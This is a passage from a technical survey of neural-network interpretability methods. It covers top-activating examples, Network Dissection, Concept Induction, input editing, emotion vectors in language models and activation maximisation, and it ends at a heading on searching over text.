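*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a typical way to display top examples for a sparse autoencoder feature. The procedure takes examples from Neuronpedia, a public archive of features, ranks them by the feature's highest activation in each text, removes duplicates and keeps up to 12. For each example, it shows up to 18 tokens on either side of the most active one and marks the stretches where the activation is at least 60% of the maximum.

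A person, or now often a language model, then looks for a pattern in the inputs that activate the unit. *DECODE* (2026) describes one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests spelling mistakes.

Several things can go wrong even when the pattern seems obvious:

- **The cause may be out of view.** Arora and colleagues found that neurons in later layers of Llama depend on increasingly distant tokens, which may lie outside the 18-token window.
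- **The top example may be an accident.** *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found features that are far more active on the marker that opens every text than on any ordinary word. A feature described as "monetary values and financial information" reached 156 on that marker. Amplifying the feature still changed the model's output in the way the description suggests, so it makes sense to exclude such markers before ranking.
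- **The list leaves out exceptions.** *DECODE* describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary gaps, where another feature is active instead. If a feature for city names is off for "Paris", its top examples will all be cities, with no sign of the gap.
- **The pattern may fit many units.** *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed human descriptions of 722 features from two language models. About 82% of the features shared their description with at least one other, and "plural nouns" described 101 of them. Those features may well respond to different plural nouns or in different contexts, but the descriptions don't record how.

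### Network Dissection

Comparing activations with labels replaces a reader's judgment with a measurement. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the best-known version, which applies to image networks. They combined several datasets in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure for each channel has five steps:

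1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image, and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Measure how well this region overlaps with the pixels labelled with each of 1,197 concepts.
5. Give the channel the label with the best overlap, provided the score is above 0.04.

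If $M_k(x)$ is the channel's region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the concept covers as many pixels as the channel's region, the channel qualifies once about 8% of its region lies on the concept. That is roughly 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the region still lies outside the concept. High scores are impossible, however, for very common concepts. If sky covers 10% of all pixels and a channel's region covers 0.5%, the channel can score at most 0.05, even when its whole region lies on sky.

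Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people 15 highly activating patches for each unit. For units that people had found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the labels and 91% of the descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Fewer labels were accepted there partly because the dataset had few labels for simple patterns. A unit that responds consistently to something the labels don't cover still gets a low score.

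They also used the procedure to test whether individual units are better targets for explanation than arbitrary directions. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random rotations of that layer, which keep all the information but mix the units together. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so individual units were better targets, at least in this network.

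Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the hand-made labels with a second network that marks 1,825 concepts in any image. They applied it to a VGG-16 network trained only to recognise types of scene, such as "airfield" or "hangar". Unit 150 matched airplanes, with an overlap of 9%, although the training data had no label for airplanes. The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs. A threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the unit does respond to airplanes, despite the low overlap score.

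*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical of the original results, noting that even the best examples had an overlap of only 30%, few units passed the 4% cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. The ceiling on scores for common concepts explains some of the low scores, but not the large share of units without any label.

Later methods tried to overcome the limits of a fixed list of labels. In 2020, Mu and Andreas searched for logical combinations of labels, such as "cat OR dog", which suit units that respond to several things. CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled images because it uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each image fits each of 20,000 common English words. It then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

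### Concept Induction

Concept Induction treats a neuron's label as a hypothesis and tests it on new images. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the 64 neurons in the next-to-last layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene.

Of 1,370 images, those that activated a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum served as positive examples for that neuron, and those at 20% or less served as negative examples. A reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories for a category, or a combination, that fits the objects in the positive images and excludes the negative ones. It ranked the candidates by coverage, the share of images that each one sorts correctly.

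The researchers next searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Label | Coverage | Images of the label that activated the neuron | Other images that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain and bushes | 0.995 | 87% | 25% |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
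| Road | 0.984 | 100% | 74% |
| Building | 0.997 | 89% | 72% |
| Casserole | 0.999 | 45% | 36% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16% | 39% |
| Plank and casserole | 0.998 | 4% | 4% |

The last three labels failed, even though their coverage was as high as the others'. Coverage is a weak test when negative images greatly outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive images and 1,000 negative, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. Without the new images, the researchers might have accepted "plank and casserole" as an explanation.

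They confirmed labels for 20 neurons, and all but the one labeled "building" also passed a statistical test on held-out images. The test compared each neuron's activations on images that matched its label with its activations on the other images.

The rule for confirming a neuron's label is weaker than the paper makes it sound. The paper says an image "activates" the crosswalk neuron if it reaches 80% of the maximum of 10.90, which is 8.72. If 91% of the held-back crosswalk images did so, as the paper reports, their average activation would have to be at least 7.9, but the paper gives it as 4.17. The figures make more sense if any activation above zero counts. In that case, a confirmed label means that the neuron is usually active for the concept, and the column for other images shows that it is often active for those too.

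Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared Concept Induction with CLIP-Dissect and with GPT-4, a language model that received lists of the objects in the images. Concept Induction produced labels for 19 neurons that passed both tests, CLIP-Dissect for 8, and GPT-4 for 25. The researchers still prefer Concept Induction, partly because GPT-4 gave only 12 distinct labels to its 25 neurons. But repeated labels could be accurate if the neurons respond to the same things, and the count doesn't show whether they do.

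### Below the highest activations

The main objection to all these methods is that the most active inputs are a small and unusual part of what a unit responds to. To measure how small, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

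| Images included | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images have almost nine times the average effect per image, so they are worth examining, but there are too few of them to account for much of what the channel does. One earlier method, MILAN, bases its descriptions on 15 images, and the version of CLIP-Dissect in this comparison uses 100.

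Setting a channel to zero may exaggerate the importance of ordinary images. If a channel activates at about 0.4 on most images, zeroing it changes the network's computation on all of them, even those where 0.4 is just a background level. Replacing the activation with its average would have been a better test of how much information the lower activations carry.

A unit's lower activations can also come from different kinds of images than its highest ones. Channel 136 in the network's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but many of the images that activate it less strongly show dogs and similar animals. A list of its top examples contains only the snow. Channel 140 responds to birds throughout its range, though the kind of bird varies with the activation level.

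Oikarinen and Weng respond by describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$\hat a(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x),$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$. For channel 136, the explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method first fits weights to the unit's whole range of activations with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero, then adds the most useful concepts one by one, up to ten.

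On images not used for fitting, the SigLIP version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. The comparison somewhat favours linear explanations, because the other methods were not designed to predict the whole range of activations. A correlation of 0.38 leaves about 86% of the variation unexplained. When the researchers replaced a channel's activations with the predicted ones, they closed only 7% of the gap between using the channel's average and using a perfect prediction.

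Part of the shortfall may arise because the explanation only adds its terms together, so it can't describe a unit that responds to dogs only when they are in snow.

A simpler remedy is to look at examples from the unit's whole activation range. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) samples texts for language model features from separate activation bands, each 0.5 wide. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applies the same idea to interventions, masking one band of a neuron's activations in Llama-3.2-3B instead of the whole neuron.

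### When the dataset changes the answer

The top-ranked inputs also depend on the dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 5 on song titles, 4 on dates and 3 on place names. The neuron looks like a detector for song titles if the dataset contains all three, but like a detector for dates if it contains no song titles.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, found this problem in BERT, an early language model. A neuron could seem to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex, and its pattern of activation could differ from one dataset to the next. A researcher who used only one dataset could therefore write a simple, convincing description that failed on another.

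The same illusion arose for weighted combinations of neurons. The paper attributes it to the geometry of BERT's internal space and to the narrow range of possible English sentences that each corpus covers. The illusion may arise because similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along a direction lie close together and share some property, even if the direction has no consistent meaning elsewhere.

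In the AlexNet rotation test, by contrast, random combinations of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves did. But Network Dissection counts matches with a fixed list of concepts across a broad dataset, while a person reading a few top sentences can accept any pattern that comes to mind. The BERT result therefore gives more reason to distrust reading top examples than to distrust measuring overlap with labels.

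More recent work has mostly dealt with the problem indirectly:

- *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counted how many parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus, supplied the top examples for each neuron it studied. Each set came from at least two. That rules out a pattern confined to one source, but two sources is a low bar. The paper also covers only neurons that promote a particular next token, and doesn't examine them below their maximum range.
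- *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features from two language models across four corpora. Its test set contains only features that are active in all four, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the features whose interpretation depends most on the choice of corpus.
- *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* reports that how interpretable its features look depends on how much text resembling the relevant task the corpus contains. A translation feature may look meaningless in a corpus with few translations.

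For sparse autoencoders, the dataset can affect the features themselves as well as their top examples. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on text unlike what the language model knows produced features that changed with the random starting point and generalized poorly to other datasets. Recording these features on a broader corpus wouldn't solve the problem.

### Concepts that occur together

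Even a perfect record of a unit's activations can't separate two concepts that always appear together. Suppose that 200 images in a dataset show snow, and 190 of them also show skis. A unit that responds only to snow would look very much like a ski detector. If its top 15 images are a random sample of the 200, the chance that all 15 contain skis is slightly less than 50%. Only the ten images with snow but no skis show the difference, and a larger dataset helps only if it has more of them.

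Labels make the overlap easier to see but don't remove it. In the first version of *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues counted an image as positive if it produced at least half of a neuron's maximum activation. For neuron 5, the program returned fifteen concepts, including table, floor, window, ceiling, chair and lamp. The neuron might respond to any of these, or to something else that furnished rooms have in common.

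New images help only if they separate features that usually appear together. Some images without crosswalks also activated the crosswalk neuron, and Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of the road triggered it. Searching for "crosswalk" returns photographs that also show roads, so these can't establish which feature activates the neuron. They also criticise CLIP-Dissect for labelling a unit "zebra" when it responds to stripes, which is the same problem.

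Testing many units on a small dataset also produces false leads, because some units will match a category by chance. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used 85 prompts to search 16,384 features of Gemma 3 4B for ones specific to paradoxes. One feature was active on 9% of the paradoxes, which can be only a handful of texts, and on none of the other prompts. The paper acknowledges that a few surface patterns could produce this result, and that it used the same prompts to select and display the features.

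Removing a unit doesn't identify its trigger either. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found that removing four units reduced VGG-16's accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81% to 64%, where chance is 50%. The units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and the researchers concluded that such matches aren't spurious. The experiment shows that the network uses these units to recognise ski resorts, but the drop could be just as large if the "snow" unit actually responded to smooth white slopes. To find out which one triggers the unit, a researcher would have to edit the picture, changing one and leaving the other.

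## Changing the input and measuring the unit's response

If a researcher replaces the snow in a photograph of a ski slope with white sand and a unit's activation hardly changes, the unit can activate without snow.

Experiments of this kind share one design. The researcher takes an input $x$, makes a copy $x'$ that differs in one property and is otherwise as similar as possible, runs both through the network, and subtracts:

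$$\Delta_k=f_k(x')-f_k(x).$$

A trained network computes the same activation every time it receives the same input, apart from rounding error. If a researcher edits the input and the unit's activation changes by more than that error, the edit must have caused the change. Researchers can't establish a cause this way from a list of the inputs that activate the unit most.

The measured change can differ from an attribution score. In the two-unit network from earlier, setting $x_2$ to 0 at the input $(3,1)$ lowers $h_2$ by 2, but integrated gradients gave $x_2$ a score of only 1 for that unit. The measured change depends only on the unit's values at the original and edited inputs, not at any points between them.

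### Covering patches of an image

In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how a channel's activation changed with the square's position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues made the method systematic a year later in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. For each image that strongly activated a unit, they made about 5,000 copies, each with a different 11-by-11-pixel patch covered. They identified the part of the image that the unit was responding to by finding the patches that changed its activation the most when covered.

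The network's design lets a unit at the end of the convolutional layers depend on a region 195 pixels wide, but in practice only a region about 70 pixels wide affected it. Network Dissection, a later method from some of the same researchers, doesn't cover parts of the image, so it needs one run per image instead of thousands.

Researchers can also change the input at random. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, made 50 copies of an image by multiplying each pixel by a random factor close to 1. They recorded every neuron's activation on each copy and ranked the neurons by how closely their activations followed the network's output. A close match is only weak evidence that a neuron affects the output, because the noise changes both. On five test images of people, 93% of the patches found through the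 top-ranked neurons included part of the person, but a ranking that used only the network's weights reached 94%.

Covering a patch of an image hides what was there but also adds something new. A grey square has four straight edges, so a unit that detects edges may become more active wherever the square is placed. Researchers can check whether the result depends on the square by repeating the test with a different filling, such as a blurred version of the same patch.

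### Deleting and replacing tokens

The same idea works for text. In 2023, Foote, Nanda and colleagues introduced *Neuron to Graph*, an automatic procedure for neurons in language models:

1. Take a text that strongly activates the neuron and cut away the beginning for as long as the activation stays high.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token and record how far the activation falls.
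3. Have a second language model suggest plausible substitutes for the tokens that mattered, and keep those that still activate the neuron.
4. Merge the results from many texts into a graph of token patterns, which can then predict the neuron's activation on new text.

The first step addresses a weakness of reading top examples, which is that the displayed window may not include what caused the unit to activate. The third step finds triggers that the original texts didn't contain. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI used the procedure to evaluate sparse autoencoder features, partly because it costs much less than having a large language model write and test descriptions.

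Replacing one token at a time can mislead, however, because deletions interact. Removing $x_1$ from the example lowers $h_2$ by 2.5, and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. These effects add up to 4.5, but removing both inputs lowers $h_2$ by only 2.5, because the separate effects count the part of the activation that needs both inputs twice.

Deleting one token at a time can miss tokens that matter. Suppose a unit is fully active whenever a review contains "dreadful" or "awful", and one review contains both. Deleting either word changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only single deletions would conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs of tokens would reveal the mistake, but a sentence of 40 tokens has 780 pairs and more than a trillion possible sets of deletions. Shapley values average a token's effect over all of these sets, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

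Deleting a token also shifts every later token one position earlier and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with another single token keeps the other tokens in place, and a plausible substitute keeps the text closer to the model's training data.

### Varying one property in steps

Comparing two inputs shows that a property matters, but not how the activation depends on it. Unit $b$ from the earlier discussion of attribution scores has activations of 0, 3 and 2 at inputs of 0, 1 and 2. Someone who tested only 0 and 2 would think the activation rises steadily.

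Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. They drew artificial curves, rotated them in small steps, and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle. Neuroscientists have long used such plots, called tuning curves, to describe cells in the visual cortex. Each neuron responded most strongly at one orientation and less as the curve rotated away from it in either direction. Other neurons responded most strongly at neighbouring angles.

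Drawn curves look little like the photographs the network learned from, so the researchers also rotated photographs that activated the neurons and got similar results. A rotated photograph doesn't isolate the curve as a drawing does, because everything in it turns together. Gorton studied the same network in 2024 and found sparse autoencoder features for curves at orientations that the known neurons covered poorly.

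### Prompts that differ in one number

Numbers are among the few properties of text that can be varied as easily as the angle of a curve. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) varied them to test what drives 171 directions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic.

Each direction stands for one emotion word, such as "happy" or "desperate". To find the directions, the researchers had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, its vector is

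$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}.$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. The vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts. They found the main directions $p_j$ in which these varied, enough to cover half of the variance, and removed them:

$$\tilde v_e=v_e-\sum_j(v_e\cdot p_j)\,p_j.$$

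The main findings also held without this step. The target was the cosine similarity between $\tilde v_e$ and the model's activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The activations came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Twelve prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user with an eviction notice, generally activated the matching vector. Because these prompts differ in almost every word, the researchers wrote templates in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain".

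As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research. The full figure tracks the "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" vectors across six templates, including one about hours without food or drink. The values, between about −0.08 and 0.08, are small for cosines, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

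Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track what the prompt means and not surface patterns in its words or numbers. Their best evidence comes from comparing layers. In a second Tylenol prompt, a user feels great and asks for more, and the dose is either 1000 or 8000 mg, so the two versions differ in a single digit. The table shows this comparison and two others:

| What differs | Early layers | Late layers |
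|---|---|---|
| 1000 or 8000 mg | No systematic difference at the digit | "Terrified" is higher for 8000 mg, most clearly at the colon |
| A marriage has been "hard" or "good", followed by an identical sentence about a party | A large difference at that word, but little in the shared sentence | A difference that continues through the shared sentence |
| Feeling or not feeling an emotion | Similar activation at the emotion word | Near zero when the user doesn't feel it |

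If the digit 8 itself activated "terrified", a difference should appear at that digit in the early layers. The difference appears only later, after the model could have combined the number with the drug and the unit of measurement.

The interpretation of this result also depends on where the researchers measured. On eight other prompts, the emotion vectors at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the first 20 tokens of the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for those at the punctuation that ended the user's message. The rise in "afraid" at the colon may therefore reflect the worried reply the model is about to write as much as its reading of the dose. The second Tylenol prompt gives better evidence that the model was responding to the dose, because "terrified" was already higher on the user's own words.

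### Replications on open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers can repeat the experiment only on different models. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with doses from 500 to 8000 mg. Hong used layer 21 of 32, the last token of each prompt, and the same number of stories as the original experiment. In the web version of the report, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, "afraid" rises with both the dose and the hours without food or drink, as in Claude.

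Across the six templates and four emotions, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction. If each trend were a coin flip, this would happen about 0.3% of the time, but four emotions measured on the same prompts aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Hong also counted 20 trends as strong, meaning a rank correlation above 0.7 in size, whether positive or negative. Since only four trends were weak, at least one of the five that went the wrong way was strong.

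Hong's result may not be typical, because Hong picked this model after it did better overall than several other open models in a smaller trial. Also, the values labelled "cosine similarity" run from −1.5 to 2.0, although a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. They may be projections, which grow with the overall size of the activations. If that size changes with the dose, some of the trends could look different as true cosines.

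Other replications tested how the vectors relate to one another instead of how they respond to edits. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) extracted emotion vectors from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and recovered an axis from negative to positive emotions in both.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found the same axis in Gemma-2-27B, a model without assistant training. The vectors' positions along it correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. But the fixed vectors that represent single tokens, before the model has processed any context, already gave 0.48. A sensible arrangement of emotions can come partly from the words alone, so it doesn't show that the vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. The number templates test this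 more directly.

Hollowell also shows why looking at the most active token isn't enough. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

Deleting a token tests whether a unit's activation depends on it in a particular text, while inserting it into other text tests whether it is enough to activate the unit without the original context. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used insertion to check features that appear to represent reasoning.

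Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary text, and selecting the features whose activations differ most. But reasoning text contains many words like "wait" and "therefore", so this method would easily select a feature that detects "wait". It could also select a feature for mathematics, because one of the reasoning datasets in the study consists of mathematics problems and the ordinary text comes from the web.

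Ma and colleagues selected the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried several ways of doing so:

- placing three tokens at the start, spreading them through the text, or swapping them for random words
- inserting common sequences of two or three tokens
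- inserting tokens together with the words that usually precede them

They then compared the feature's highest activation in each text with and without the insertion, and measured the difference in standard deviations.

Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and taking the best result from any kind of insertion. In the 14 combinations from the three main models, 44% of the features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. The average rise was between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations, about as large as the original difference between reasoning and ordinary text, which averaged 0.7 to 1.0. For many of these features, inserting a few words reproduced the difference that had made them look like reasoning features, which weakens that interpretation.

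A control that inserts unrelated tokens would make the result stronger, because inserting a few words into the middle of a web page disrupts the text, and some features may respond to that disruption.

Ma and colleagues suggest why autoencoders might favour such words. Suppose reasoning produces one constant signal of size 1, from a word like "wait", and a varied signal of the same total size spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 in each. The penalty that keeps an autoencoder sparse shrinks every value toward zero. If it subtracts 0.2, the word's signal is still 0.8, but most of the varied signal's values become zero. About 64% of the word's squared size would survive, compared with about 1% of the varied signal's. The paper offers this idealised calculation as motivation for its experiments, not as an account of how autoencoders train.

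The remaining features didn't respond noticeably to insertion, so the researchers tested 248 of them with edits written by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini's task was to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature to at least half its maximum, and to paraphrase reasoning text so that the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. Gemini also made the final classifications, and labeled none of the 248 a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

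The result of zero out of 248 partly reflects how demanding the test is. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even a good feature for a concrete concept might fail such a search. Running the same procedure on features with well-established meanings would show how often it rejects a correct interpretation. The paper also notes that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a word and the reasoning around it. The result is therefore evidence against calling these individual features reasoning features, but it doesn't show that the models have no internal representation of reasoning.

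### Which part of the edit mattered

Even a small edit changes several things at once. Raising a dose from 1000 mg to 8000 mg changes how dangerous it is, but also the size of the number, its first digit, and how often people write it. A change from 500 to 8000 may also change the number of tokens. Each of these could affect a unit, and the measured difference doesn't show which ones did.

One remedy is to make the same edit where it should have no emotional effect:

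$$\big[f(\text{8000 mg})-f(\text{1000 mg})\big]-\big[f(\text{8000 steps})-f(\text{1000 steps})\big].$$

Subtracting the second difference removes any effect the numbers have in both contexts. Templates in which a larger number is good news are also useful, because a unit that responds only to large numbers would move the same way whether the larger number is good news or bad. Neither control rules out a response to rare phrases, since "8000 mg" may be rarer than "8000 steps".

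A probe that is active on "I am furious" may be detecting anger or just the word "furious". To distinguish these cases, *A Keyword-Free Clinical Stimulus Battery for Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion* provides 192 short stories that each evoke one of eight emotions without naming it. Each is paired with a neutral story that has the same characters, setting, length and structure. The emotion word can't explain a difference in the probe's response to the two stories, but the events might, because they still have to differ.

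Researchers have to balance isolating a property against keeping the input natural. Inserting one token leaves everything else unchanged but can produce text that nobody would write, while rewriting a whole passage produces natural text but changes dozens of words. Researchers can be more confident in a conclusion when both kinds of edit support it, as the drawn curves and rotated photographs did for the curve detectors.

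These experiments don't show whether the model uses the unit, because they change only the input. To test use, Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to Claude's activations while it read pairs of activities and chose between them. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's effect on the scores had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly the vector had been associated with preferred activities.

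In Hong's replication on Llama, the same correlation was −0.96. Adding the vector for "content" lowered the scores by 4.6 points, and only 3 of the 35 vectors moved them in the expected direction. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's strong suppression of unsafe activities when positive vectors are added. The two models responded similarly to a rising dose of Tylenol, but adding the vectors had opposite effects on their choices.

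## Generating inputs that maximise an activation

In activation maximisation, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step to make a chosen unit more active, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers then examine the resulting image or text for clues about what the unit responds to. Unlike editing an input, this technique doesn't require an existing text or picture, or a guess about which property to change. Researchers also call it feature visualisation when they use it to generate images.

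### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique. They looked for the input

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} f_k(x),$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input as a vector and $\rho$ is the average length of the examples in the dataset. The program computes the gradient of the unit with respect to the input, moves the input a small step in that direction, and rescales it to length $\rho$. It repeats this until the activation stops rising.

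Without the limit on length, the program could raise many units' activations indefinitely by making the input larger. Take $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-2.5)$ from the earlier two-unit network. The input $(3,1)$ has a length of $\sqrt{10}$ and gives an activation of 2.5. The best input of that length is about $(1.41,2.83)$, which is proportional to the weights $(1,2)$ and gives 4.57. For $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the best input of that length is about $(2.24,-2.24)$, but no real pixel could have a negative value. Erhan and colleagues allowed such values because keeping pixels in their normal range gave worse results.

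Maximising the value before the unit's nonlinearity, as Erhan and colleagues did, also lets a search start where a ReLU unit is off.

Researchers generated inputs that maximised the activation of individual units in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. For units in the third layer, they tried nine random starting points and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. Each pattern activated mainly the unit it was made for.

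### Why the raw result looks like noise

Simply optimising an image to maximise a unit's activation mostly produces noise on large image classifiers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) found that the image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that cause a network to make mistakes.

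The noise in these generated images is not fully understood, but part of it seems to come from the way networks shrink images. Many layers move their filters two pixels at a time. If a filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel along each row lies under two filter positions, and the pixels in between lie under one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every second pixel, and each optimisation step adds a little more of a checkerboard pattern to the image.

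A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large activation if they all push the unit in the same direction. The objective doesn't reward the image for looking like anything recognisable.

Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, called a regulariser:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big[f_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big].$$

$R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation to give up for a more natural one. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it suppresses noise but also weakens real edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. This discourages patterns that raise the activation only at one exact position.

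*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers to get more recognisable images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) searched only among images produced by a second network, a generator of realistic images. The results look almost real. Olah and colleagues caution that with such a method it may be unclear what came from the unit and what from the generator.

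"Feature Visualization" describes regularisation as a spectrum. With no regulariser, the search finds adversarial noise. The strongest regulariser would allow only images from the dataset, which brings back the problem that a unit's top-activating images can share features that don't cause its activation.

Their own method also adjusts the strengths of wave patterns in the image instead of individual pixels, and scales coarse and fine patterns so that neither dominates. This affects which maximum the search reaches but doesn't change the maxima themselves.

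### One position or the whole channel

In an image network, the user must choose whether to maximise one neuron or a whole channel. *Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for the feature-visualisation library Lucent, describes both. The neuron objective uses the activation at one position, by default the centre. The channel objective, which is the library's default, uses the average activation over all positions.

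Maximising a single neuron should produce one wheel, in the limited region of the image that the neuron depends on. With the channel objective, a wheel that gives an activation of 10 at one of 196 positions and 0 elsewhere raises the average by only 0.05. The easiest way to raise it further is to add more wheels, so the image fills with copies. A picture covered in dog eyes is therefore not evidence that the unit needs more than one eye to activate.

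Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. They also maximised combinations of units. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for example, produced a black-and-white mosaic.

One optimised image can leave out much of what a unit responds to. For one channel, the image showed the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Natural images that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. For another unit, the same method produced images of cats, foxes and cars. But the added term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, so these images also need checking against natural ones.

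### Searching over text

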